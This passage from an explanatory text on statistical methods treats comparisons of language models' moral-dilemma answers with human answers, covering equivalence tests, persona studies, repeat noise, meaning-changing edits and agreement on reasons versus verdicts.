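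The evidence doesn't distinguish hedging from better prediction, though the existing data could do much to help. Mixing in coin flips multiplies all nine effects by the same factor, which leaves their cosine similarity to the human profile unchanged. A consistent rise in cosine similarity under dropout would therefore suggest a better match.

### The smallest difference of interest

Even a real improvement may be too small to matter. The smallest difference of interest is the smallest change in a score that would affect the study's conclusion or the decision it informs. On a two-option dilemma, a change of 0.02 in distance means the gap between the model's and people's shares changes by two percentage points. A hospital choosing between two prompts might decide to ignore anything smaller.

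The researcher has to set this limit before she sees the data, and in the units of the score she will use, because a limit of 0.02 means something quite different for absolute differences than for Jensen–Shannon divergence. The noise floor alone can't determine the limit, because it shows which changes are hard to detect, not which ones matter. Wording noise is more relevant, because if users phrase their questions in many ways, a gain smaller than the effect of an ordinary rewording will make little difference to any of them.

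An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they are compatible with no difference. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a limit of 0.02, one test checks whether the data rule out a rise in the distance of 0.02 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a fall of 0.02 or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can call the change negligible.

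Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the fall in distance runs from −0.005 to 0.015. The estimate is 0.005, and the standard error is 0.02/3.92, or 0.0051. The two test statistics are

$$\frac{0.005 + 0.02}{0.0051} = 4.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.02 - 0.005}{0.0051} = 2.9$$

Both z statistics exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%. The p-value of the equivalence test is the larger of the two p-values, about 0.002, so the change is negligible by the chosen standard.

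A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. Here it runs from −0.003 to 0.013, so it passes. With a limit of 0.01, the interval would have crossed the limit and the result would have been inconclusive. Because the conclusion can depend on the limit, a researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

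The two kinds of test can be combined in several ways. All the results below use a limit of 0.02.

| 95% interval for the fall in distance | Significant difference? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 to 0.015 | No | Negligible |
| −0.011 to 0.031 | No | Unclear: there may be no change or one that matters |
| 0.004 to 0.014 | Yes | A real change, but negligible |
| 0.005 to 0.035 | Yes | A real change that may or may not matter |
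| 0.025 to 0.045 | Yes | A real change that matters |

The nurse persona's interval runs from −0.011 to 0.031, so the difference is not significant. However, the study was too small to show that the persona has no effect. Even if the persona truly left the average distance unchanged, an equivalence test on 200 dilemmas would have had only about a 19% chance of success. An 80% chance would have required about 480 dilemmas.

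The model's choices can also differ even when the change in average distance is negligible, because shifts on individual dilemmas can cancel out, as they nearly did for the nurse persona. To claim that the choices are unchanged, researchers need an equivalence test on the choice shares or the flip rate.

### Separating persona effects from repeat noise

Researchers often give a model a persona to try to move its choices towards those of a particular group. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave three models 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, such as conservative and progressive or older and younger. They had each model answer 10,000 scenarios per persona, then measured the distance between each persona's AMCEs and those of the matching human group.

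| Model | No persona | Closest persona | Farthest persona | Personas closer than no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.707 (older) | 1.160 (progressive) | 6 of 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.015 | 0.694 (Eastern) | 1.077 (conservative) | 13 of 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.225 | 1.095 (Western) | 1.315 (younger) | 7 of 14 |

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, while conservative and progressive humans hardly differed. The conservative persona favoured people of higher social status, and the progressive persona those of lower status.

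Kim and colleagues' main results include no repeat runs of the same persona and no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, sampling 10,000 scenarios could by itself make two runs of the same persona appear about 0.1 apart, or less because the runs used the same scenarios. The political gap of 0.48 is far too large to be sampling noise. But GPT-4o's distance was 0.847 with the low-income persona and 0.852 without any persona, and a difference that small is well within the noise.

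It is also unclear whether the personas worked by making the models imitate the groups named. GPT-3.5's answers moved closer to human answers with both the "PhD" and "high school" personas, and with both the male and female ones. Kim and colleagues note that some preferences in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shifted in the same direction whatever the persona, for example towards saving pedestrians. Perhaps any added sentence of this kind would have had a similar effect. The human reference also changes, because the study appears to compare the no-persona answers with all respondents but each persona's answers with its own group. A better check would score every persona against both groups in its pair. If the "older" persona matches younger people at least as well as older people, the model isn't imitating older people in particular.

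Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, built repeat noise into their design. They gave 15 models 100 personas and asked each persona the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses ratings from 0 to 5. Every combination of persona and question ran ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. This allowed them to calculate two quantities:

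- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the average rating across personas, averaged over questions.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the typical standard deviation across the ten repeats of the same persona and question.

The table converts robustness back into a standard deviation, so that both columns are in rating points.

| Model | Spread across repeats | Spread across personas |
|---|---|---|
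| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The persona effects are clearly real. Even for DeepSeek V3, the noise left after averaging over ten repeats accounts for only around 2% of the variance between personas. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses repeat noise. In the OpenAI models that Costa and colleagues tested at other temperatures, robustness fell rapidly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less.

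Costa and colleagues also treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Model family explains 54% of the variation in susceptibility (p = 0.14). They conclude that susceptibility does not depend on family, and that it probably comes from initial training on text rather than later training as an assistant. But with only 15 models in six families, family would explain about 36% of the variation by chance alone, so the data are compatible with either no family effect or a substantial one.

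Neither study can show that a persona brings a model closer to people for the right reason. Costa and colleagues separate persona effects from the variation between repeated runs, but they have no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues compare the model with human answers but did not repeat their runs. Both studies used only one wording for each persona. To support this claim, a study could run each persona several times, in several wordings, and score its answers against both the matching human group and the opposite one.

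### Small edits that change the meaning

A model can pass every check above on one set of dilemmas and still respond to different features of them than people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests this by changing a few words in 30 short scenarios so that their meaning changes. A model that resembles people should change its answer after these edits, unlike after the harmless rewordings in earlier sections, where a changed answer was treated as a flaw.

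The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times.

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
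| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario. Almost 190 people rated each version, so sampling error explains very little of that shift. The models' ratings moved much less: 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

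The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. A study that used only the originals would have found an almost perfect match. The researchers suspect that models respond to the similarity of the text rather than its meaning, partly because texts like the originals are common in training data.

All four models are old, and newer ones may respond to the changed words. Some of the edited scenarios are absurd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about the edited versions in general. The method is still useful for any dilemma study, because a researcher can add small edits that change people's choices and check whether the model's choices move in the same direction.

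### The same verdict for different reasons

People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement tasks, for *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and, for three of the five task types, chose their reasons from a list. Seven models did the same.

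Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the verdicts alone would suggest that these models judge much as people do.

The reasons differed more. In one task, annotators judge whether a person's excuse for not doing something is reasonable. For example, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across this task, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Models also cited promise-keeping less often than people did. Russo and colleagues found a related pattern on their Reddit dilemmas, where models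 often invoked the same values as people but relied on a narrower set.

Such differences could matter in new cases. A model that rejects the toll excuse because stealing is wrong might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing. The study doesn't test this prediction. The size of the difference also depends on the comparison.

| Overlap in reasons | Between annotators | Between annotators and models |
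|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, principles cited | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Excuses, principles cited | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Excuses, main reason | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Fairness, main reason | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The overlap between people and models is lower in every row, but the annotators' reasons also differ a lot from each other. Machidon and colleagues stress that models agree with one another much more than with people, but the overlap among the annotators is the better benchmark for judging whether models reason differently from people. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, and with only five annotators, one person's habits could shift the human profile noticeably. The reasons are also self-reported, and Machidon and colleagues note that a model's stated reason may not have caused its verdict.

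### What agreement on outcomes is good for

Agreement on verdicts is still useful despite these findings. It is easy to compute and to compare across models, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. For someone forecasting a survey, only the outcome matters, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. Outcomes also affect other people. For example, a patient who is denied a kidney is no better off if the model cited the right principle. Disagreement with nearly everyone on an easy case is also a useful warning, whatever reasons the model gives.

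Agreement is weaker evidence when the claim is about moral judgement in general. According to Libert and colleagues, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and co-authors distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that measure only outputs face what Haas and co-authors call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

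A model's distance from human choices doesn't quite measure its moral performance, because the majority's choice may not be morally acceptable. If 70% of respondents discriminate against a group of patients, a model that stops discriminating will move further from the human choices.

Some researchers have begun to test competence more directly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict is right and too little on the quality of the reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them and combines them into a judgement. They found that several models were worse than people at picking out the relevant features in new scenarios. Their scores depend on ethicists' answers as a baseline, and they raise the same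 questions about how many experts answered, how much they disagreed and whether the model would give the same reasons again.
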